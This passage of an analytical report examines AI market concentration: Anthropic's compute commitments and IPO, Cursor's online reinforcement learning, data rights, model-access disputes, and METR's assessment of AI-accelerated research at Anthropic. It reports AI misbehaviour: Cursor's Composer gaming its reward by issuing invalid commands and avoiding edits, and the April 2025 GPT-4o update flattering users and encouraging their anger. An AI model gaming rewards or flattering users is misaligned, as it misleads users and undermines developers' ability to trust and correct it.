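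Getting electricity also takes time, since new data centres need grid connections and often new power stations. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. Observer says the company reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this.

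Capital may run short too. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and noted that this already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profit. Once the leaders have absorbed most existing compute, they can't quadruple their own each year unless spending more than doubles each year. From a base of $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. Progress could continue even if spending stopped growing, since a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

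Price competition weakens the cycle by reducing revenue. Once a developer has paid to train a model, it gains from any sale above the cost of serving it, so rivals can push prices well below what they need to fund research. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports discounts of up to 75% in mid-2026 and interprets them as a bet that the survivors will later collect monopoly profits. The article also claims that AI companies lose money on nearly all their users, which is hard to reconcile with the 85-cent figure for Anthropic.

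But Anthropic would have trouble offering such a discount on all its sales. If it had charged a quarter of its prices for the same use, its revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been about $4.1 billion. That would have covered the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers and left $1.7 billion for training, research and internal use, which cost at least $5.9 billion. Heavier use at the lower price would make up some of the lost revenue, if Anthropic had the compute to serve it. Lower prices also make it easier for rivals to build on the same models.

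### Commitments made before the revenue arrives

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Those customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So far they have increased their spending. For every $100 that a group of customers spent a year earlier, it was spending about $900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of the revenue is less secure, though. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

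Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments vary because they include different things. Reuters put the total at $518 billion, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, and found that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity. In October, press tallies that included conditional deals reached $807 billion. Anthropic's own figure from 10 November is $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts.

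The timing of Anthropic's compute payments matters more than the total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Ashika Institutional Equities, a brokerage cited by Business Today, estimates that Anthropic breaks even at $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue per dollar of committed compute. On that estimate, its revenue over the year would have to average 25% to 30% above the third-quarter rate, which looks achievable for a company that grew by more than 40% in a single quarter. But about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and to break even on the payments due after September 2027, Anthropic would need a little over twice its present revenue each year.

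Anthropic's share offering raised about $91.6 billion, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought another $26 billion of shares directly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the cash the company already had at $131 billion. The total, almost $250 billion, would cover more than half of the payments due by 2030 even if customers paid nothing.

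The next developer to seek funding may find investors less generous. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offering price of $83. Chip stocks had by then fallen roughly 40% from their June peak, according to *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily.

### Would a bust increase concentration?

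A financial bust would interrupt the revenue cycle for everyone, but Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects it to increase concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those of the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The AI build-out resembles railway construction fairly closely in size and financing. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% of GDP a year. Spending on railways equalled 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. Railway companies also borrowed to build far ahead of demand, and many failed in the Panic of 1873.

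A crash could favour the largest firms. Companies that need new funding would run out of cash, and companies with profits from advertising, software or retail could buy their chips and hire their staff cheaply. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* makes a similar point about large technology firms' ability to absorb losses. Consultants at AlixPartners, quoted in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation*, expect start-ups to merge into bigger platforms first and smaller cloud companies to follow. Anthropic's cash makes it more likely to survive than a developer that still has to raise its next round.

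But a bust would also make it cheaper to compete. Data centres would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and rents would fall. Open-weight models would remain available, and Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* raises the possibility that these leftover assets could support later innovation. Today's largest firms might not be the ones to buy the bankrupt firms' assets. OpenAI and Anthropic have enormous fixed commitments, and the hyperscalers have committed most of their operating profits to construction and hold stakes in developers whose value would collapse.

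This reply is strong for ordinary uses of AI, where a model somewhat behind the frontier is often good enough, but weaker at the frontier itself. AI chips lose value as newer ones do more work for the same electricity, unlike a bankrupt railway's track, which a buyer could run trains on for decades. A frontier training run would also still cost billions, at a time when hardly anyone would lend to a newcomer. Wheeler is therefore probably right about frontier training and the ownership of compute, but the market for cheaper models could well become more open.

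Much would depend on what governments did in the meantime. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who sees a crash as an opportunity to reform the technology sector. Ramzanali wants lawmakers to prepare before it happens, because policies written during a crisis tend to be hasty and insufficient.

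## How products gather users and how their use improves the models

A developer can charge other companies to use its model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, or it can build a product around the model and sell that directly. Brookings attributes the recent move towards products to price pressure. Competing models have become so alike that selling access looks like a commodity business, and developers want the higher margins of finished applications to pay for their data centres. A product also gives the developer its own users and the records of use needed for the data cycle.

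### Products that developers build with their own models

Coding tools are the best-documented case. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI sells a similar tool called Codex. Both are agents, meaning that a user describes a task and the model reads files, writes code and runs commands until it signals that the task is finished. Each company also uses its tool to develop the tool itself, which is close to what Engelbart meant by bootstrapping.

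Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, has given the most specific numbers. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he counted 259 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in thirty days and said Claude Code had written every line. The changes added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. By June it was eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*.

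*How Codex is built* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex team releases new versions of the Codex app internally up to three or four times a day, and that the team estimates Codex generated more than 90% of the app's code. Another OpenAI team spent five months building an internal product with no handwritten code. Lopopolo (2026) estimates in *Harness engineering* that this took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. That figure is an informed guess, because nobody built the same product by hand for comparison.

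All these figures come from companies that sell the tools, and a tool's share of the code is not the same as its share of the work, since people still chose what to build and decided whether the result was acceptable. Fast development also doesn't guarantee a lasting product. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes the first Android version of OpenAI's video app, which four engineers built, according to Fortune (2026). The app reached first place in Google's app store on launch day, but OpenAI had discontinued Sora by the end of the following April.

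The evidence that a better model brings in users is stronger. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Claude Code's revenue grew rapidly after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. It reached $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 and overtook the revenue of Cursor, an independent code editor that had popularised AI-assisted programming and had been one of Anthropic's best customers.

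### From a user's session to a training run

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a payment form. The agent reads six files, edits two and runs the tests. The programmer keeps one edit, undoes the other, complains that the login page no longer works and asks again.

This session leaves several kinds of evidence about the model. The programmer can rate a response explicitly by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but most people rarely bother. Keeping an edit, discarding it or repeating a request gives an implicit signal. These signals are far more plentiful because they take no extra effort. The session also leaves a full record of what the agent did, including each command and its result. The model's developer can use this record to find where the agent went wrong, or turn the task into an exercise for later models.

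The developer then has to filter the records. It removes sessions that it has no right to use, and should also remove private details, duplicates and attempts to manipulate the training. It can use the remaining records for two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

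GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, fine-tuned the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in its Copilot tool. Fine-tuning could show the model what a good edit looks like but not what makes an edit bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning with an automated grader. This also let it train on a much larger stock of unlabelled code. User behaviour is therefore one of several sources of reward, and a grader can partly replace it.

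### Cursor's live training

Cursor has published more than most companies about training on live use. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next action and shows a suggestion, which they can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company used these keypresses to train the model.

In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

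0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below that point. Cursor could set any other threshold *τ* with a reward of 1 − *τ* for acceptance and −*τ* for rejection. The real rule also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

To improve the model, Cursor needs to know how a small change in its parameters *θ* would change its average reward *J*. A standard result called the policy gradient theorem gives the answer:

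∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, *π* is the probability that the model does it, and *R* is the reward. ∇ is the direction and rate of change as the parameters vary, and E is an average over many cases. Each case changes the parameters to make the model's action more likely if the user accepted it and less likely if the user rejected it.

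The average has to come from the model that Cursor is improving. After each update, the old records describe the previous model's behaviour, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new records. In September 2025, one round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrived in that time, though many would have produced no visible suggestion. This kind of learning needs current users, so a rival couldn't reproduce it by buying an archive of old sessions. But Cursor was a start-up when it reached this volume, so another company with one successful product could reach it too.

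The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative and the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost the whole gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which makes the editor less annoying but is a fairly narrow improvement.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer 1.5 changed as follows.

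| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These gains are useful for a product at this scale, but small compared with the difference between model generations. Cursor is also judging its own method, and the table doesn't give the starting rates.

Cursor built a later version, Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. So even a company with an unusually good supply of user data got most of its model's ability from other sources.

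### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Training on use works only as well as the reward measures what users want. Jackson and colleagues report two failures. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

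GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a milder version. GitHub had optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It also began to count how many of the accepted characters programmers kept.

A coding tool produces code that can be checked, but in conversation the user's approval may be almost the only signal. Relying on that signal can go badly, as OpenAI found when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more flattering. The model agreed with users' doubts, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

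OpenAI explained the failure that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the flattery worse in some cases.

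The tests before release didn't stop the flattering version. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the data cycle, because the same users whose ratings had helped cause the fault also approved of the result in testing. A larger sample of the same ratings would have measured their preference for flattery more precisely without correcting it.

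### Whose data developers can use

Developers can't train on everything their users do. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. Google had a similar arrangement for the Gemini app, and human reviewers read some of the conversations. Anthropic had started asking its consumer users whether they would allow training, and kept chats and coding sessions for up to five years if they did.

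None of the three trained by default on data from business plans or paid API access. With the models it released in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, but said it wouldn't train new models on that data.

These rules weaken the link between revenue and data. A bank may pay millions for access and add nothing to the training data, while a student on a free account may contribute every conversation. Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI but a much smaller audience, so it probably gets less training data per dollar of revenue. Businesses also use the models for much of the skilled work that developers most want them to learn. Developers can still learn from these customers in other ways, such as through their complaints or their choice of models, but these reveal much less than session records.

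### Does more use make a market tip?

The simplest theory of the data cycle is that quality rises with a product's share of use. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, write it as a formula for the usefulness *U* of a supplier:

*U* = *q*/*c* + *ηm*,

where *q* is performance, *c* is cost, *m* is how well the supplier fits its customers' existing work, and *η* is the weight of that fit. They assume that *m* grows with past use and that more tasks go to more useful suppliers. They conclude that tasks concentrate on the supplier with the highest sustained usefulness.

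This is too strong as it stands, as a small example shows. Take two suppliers with equal performance and cost, and let *m* be each one's share of use in the previous round. If customers choose by a standard rule that favours the more useful supplier without excluding the other, a supplier with share *s* has a share in the next round of

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(2*s* − 1))).

The number *k* combines how much past use improves the product with how strongly customers respond. With *k* at 1, a supplier that starts at 60% drops to 55%, then to about 52.5%, and its lead eventually disappears. With *k* at 3, the same supplier rises to 65%, then 71%, and settles at about 93%. Near an even split, *k*/2 is the next round's lead as a multiple of the current one, the same role *r* played in the earlier example of a feedback loop. Past use can therefore improve a product without causing tipping. Shu and Wei offer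 no measurements that would show which case applies to AI.

*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways a firm learns from its customers. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for others, as when Cursor trains on everyone's accepted edits. This gives an advantage to a firm with many customers. In within-user learning, the product improves for the customer who supplied the data, as when a chatbot remembers a user's preferences. This makes existing customers reluctant to leave, even if a rival has a better product for newcomers. In the paper's model, how long an advantage lasts depends on the shape of the learning curve, how far each firm has moved along it, and which firm customers expect to do well.

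*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) reaches a more worrying conclusion. In its model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and data from users makes quality cheaper to produce. The firm with more users can match any improvement by its rival at lower cost. The rival therefore invests less, so the leader has little reason to invest much either. Under mild conditions, the market tips toward one firm and innovation slows. A firm that dominates one market may also be able to use its data to take over a connected one. If the two firms share their user data, the market need not tip.

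Which of these models best fits the real world depends on how quickly the value of extra data declines. Some decline is inevitable, because the error in an estimated rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion 25% of the time, a developer with 10,000 cases can estimate that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and one with a million cases can estimate it to within about 0.04. The second developer has a hundred times the data, but the added precision would hardly affect any decision. More users help most with rare requests, which a smaller developer may see only a few times.

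Web search has the longest record of evidence. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied changes in how long Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing kept search logs, and found little evidence that storing less history made results less accurate. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used a field experiment and Microsoft's records to estimate that giving Microsoft access to Google's query and click data might have only a limited effect on market shares. Users' inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality seemed to matter more.

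But old logs differ from current users, and neither study shows that scale is worthless. The US federal court that ruled against Google in 2024 found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that user data improved search at every stage. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) also found, in data from Yahoo, that results for a query improved as more people searched for it. The search evidence is consistent with more data improving results a lot for rare queries but very little for common ones.

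AI could depend on user data more than search does, because people ask for a wider range of things and the tasks are longer. It could also depend less on user data, because a language model learns general skills from text and can apply them to requests nobody has made before. AI developers can also pay experts to judge answers, whereas search engines have no real substitute for clicks. The advantage from user data seems more likely to fade with scale than to keep growing, but this is a judgement by analogy, and nobody outside the developers has measured the learning curve for a frontier model.

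### Can models learn economic skills without users?

The strongest claim for user data is that models cannot learn most kinds of work without it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the material for practising most jobs. The internet holds an enormous amount of programmers' actual work, in the form of code, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and notes that no public archive records how founders close a funding round.

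On this view, more efficient learning wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation also depends on real data, because a developer can't check whether a simulated negotiation resembles a real one without access to real ones. How good a product or deal is also depends partly on how other people respond to it, and their preferences may only become visible when someone makes them an offer. Reed concludes that models will have to learn most economic skills from deployment, though he warns that his claims are "bombastic".

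The opposing view is that models can generate their own problems and check the answers. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. Mathematical proofs and programs with good tests can be checked in a similar way. If a model can keep producing problems at the edge of its ability, a developer with few users but plenty of compute can train it as well as a developer with a billion users.

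Cursor's experience partly supports both arguments. Jackson and colleagues say that training in simulated coding environments has worked very well, but that the user is the hardest part to simulate. Self-generated problems can teach a model to write code that passes a test, but they are less helpful for teaching it to work out what a user meant or whether the user will be happy to maintain the code. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. User data therefore still has some value even in programming, the field where automatic checks work best.

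Reed's argument is weaker when he concludes that the data must come from deployment because it isn't on the internet. Developers can also hire lawyers or salespeople to do realistic tasks, buy records from companies, or run a business themselves. Reed accepts running a business as an alternative, but calls it slow and expensive. The cost of these alternatives would still favour rich developers, though not necessarily those with the most users. His argument also implies that companies with detailed records of real work could charge a lot for them.

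The two views lead to different forecasts about concentration. If models need deployment to learn most skills, the developer with the widest use has an advantage that money alone can't quickly remove. People with the hardest problems also tend to choose the most capable model, so its developer would get the most instructive data. If training on checkable problems is enough, the developer with the most compute has the advantage. The evidence so far favours the second forecast for mathematics and much of programming. Reed could well be right about sales, management or medicine. He expects developers to respond by entering such fields one at a time and running the businesses themselves.

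### Competing with customers

When a developer enters a new field, it often competes with companies that already buy its model. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, competes with Cursor, which buys Anthropic's models. In February 2026 Anthropic also released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell software and information to those professions, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors overreacted, because most law firms will still want an outside vendor to check the software. But it does see a conflict of interest. A developer can refuse its model to a rival product, or supply it on worse terms, while giving its own product full access.

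Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product without its approval. Read literally, that could cover any coding, legal or financial application once Anthropic sells one of its own. Google and OpenAI have narrower clauses aimed at competing models.

Anthropic has cut off companies' access to Claude several times. In 2025 it stopped supplying Windsurf, a coding-tool start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. An Anthropic executive said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That August Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before the launch of GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Refusing OpenAI and xAI is easier to defend because they develop rival models. Windsurf is a harder case because Anthropic was promoting Claude Code to the same programmers.

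Brookings doubts that such refusals work for now. A coding start-up that loses Claude can switch to a model of similar quality from OpenAI or Google. If all three refuse, it can use an open-weight model from China. Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money already uses one. Brookings still favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but expects little help from current US antitrust law or from Congress.

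Cursor responded to Claude Code by giving priority to its own models, which required compute. In April 2026, according to Sacra, it agreed a deal that gave it access to xAI's data centres and gave xAI access to Cursor's large collection of programmers' edits. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, also got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and completed the purchase on 14 August. The purchase shows that a developer with a relatively small share of the coding market can buy a source of user data, though very few companies could pay that price.

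Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited period after a change of owner.

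OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as using model access as a competitive weapon, which would strengthen Codex. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The immediate effect would have been limited. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, and programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts.

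The cutoff never happened; on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

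OpenAI's only explanation for the reversal is that the two teams had made technical progress. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its share offering, and that SpaceX wants OpenAI to rent its data centres, as Anthropic does. Either motive would fit the view that refusing a large customer is expensive. But Grok Build has a wealthy owner, its own models and several other suppliers. A small start-up without these would have had 76 days between OpenAI's notice and the planned cutoff to move its users to another model, and would have had much less to offer in a negotiation.

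## How developers use their own models in AI research

Developers can use the coding agents they sell, and stronger models they haven't released, to help build their next model. This research cycle could run even in a company with no customers. How much it speeds up development depends on which parts of the research the models can do and how long the other parts still take.

### What models do at each step

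A research project usually starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at algebra. Researchers can use models to generate questions like this and summarise what others have tried. People still decide which questions to pursue, partly because answering each one uses scarce compute. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities.

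Writing code for experiments is the part of AI research that models have automated most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review while Claude writes much of the code. An agent can then start a training run, detect and fix a crash, and compare the scores. Karpathy's agent worked on Nanochat for days in roughly this way. But a run that needs a thousand chips for a week still takes a week when a model writes the code, unless someone finds a more efficient way to do it.

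Developers also use models to make training data. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles written by people. A model then chose the better of two answers, a job that developers had mostly given to people.

Developers also use their models to improve the software that runs on AI chips, especially kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic arithmetic. Models do well at this because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

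People and models share the work of judging results. Automated tests and models acting as graders can score thousands of answers, but people still make most of the decisions about whether a higher score reflects a real improvement and whether to risk an expensive training run on it.

### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, shows in detail how a model can help produce its successor. Training involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, called matrices. A chip can't hold a whole matrix in its fastest memory, so a kernel cuts it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the size. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the system searched for better ones:

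1. Engineers supplied the existing rules as a program, with an automatic test of how fast the kernel ran on matrices of the shapes that Google actually uses.
2. Gemini models read earlier versions of the program with their scores, and proposed changes.
3. The system ran each new version and kept the most promising ones as starting points for the next round.

The kernels became 23% faster on average. The search took days, compared with months of work for engineers.

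A 23% gain became a 1% gain because of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With a speedup *s* of 1.23, a 1% saving means these kernels took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so making them even faster could not have saved more than about 5%.

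Novikov and colleagues say the gains are moderate and take months to feed back into later versions of AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test for every problem, so it can't help much with choosing what to research.

### What the developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much research their models do. The simplest is the share of code that the models write. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

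In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption because a model may write three lines where a person would write one. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

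Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole, and rates how far Claude can take a piece of work on its own. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrate what AI can do. The 80% and 26% figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much research work doesn't involve writing code.

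Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The score is the old running time divided by the new one. According to Anthropic's technical reports on its models, the average score rose from about 3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16.5 for Opus 4.5 that November, and to about 52 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a score of 4. These scores are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train Claude, because the test program leaves plenty of room for improvement, while specialists have already tuned the code for frontier models. That earlier tuning is why Google considered a 1% saving notable.

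On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern", which handles tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

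### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

All of these measures come from the companies themselves. The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

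METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

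The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated an acceleration factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic's models improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
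| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Anthropic published the 1.7 figure with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure is higher because it also covers newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The public models alone would have given much weaker evidence of acceleration.

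The index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check. METR also warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. It therefore limits its overall conclusion to well-specified tasks, on which it thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

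METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting people rather than doing research alone. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the reasoning: a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

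### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In return, METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either.

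Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules.

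Under that policy, Anthropic reaches a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. It plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own development by then. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR also read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

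METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration overall. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

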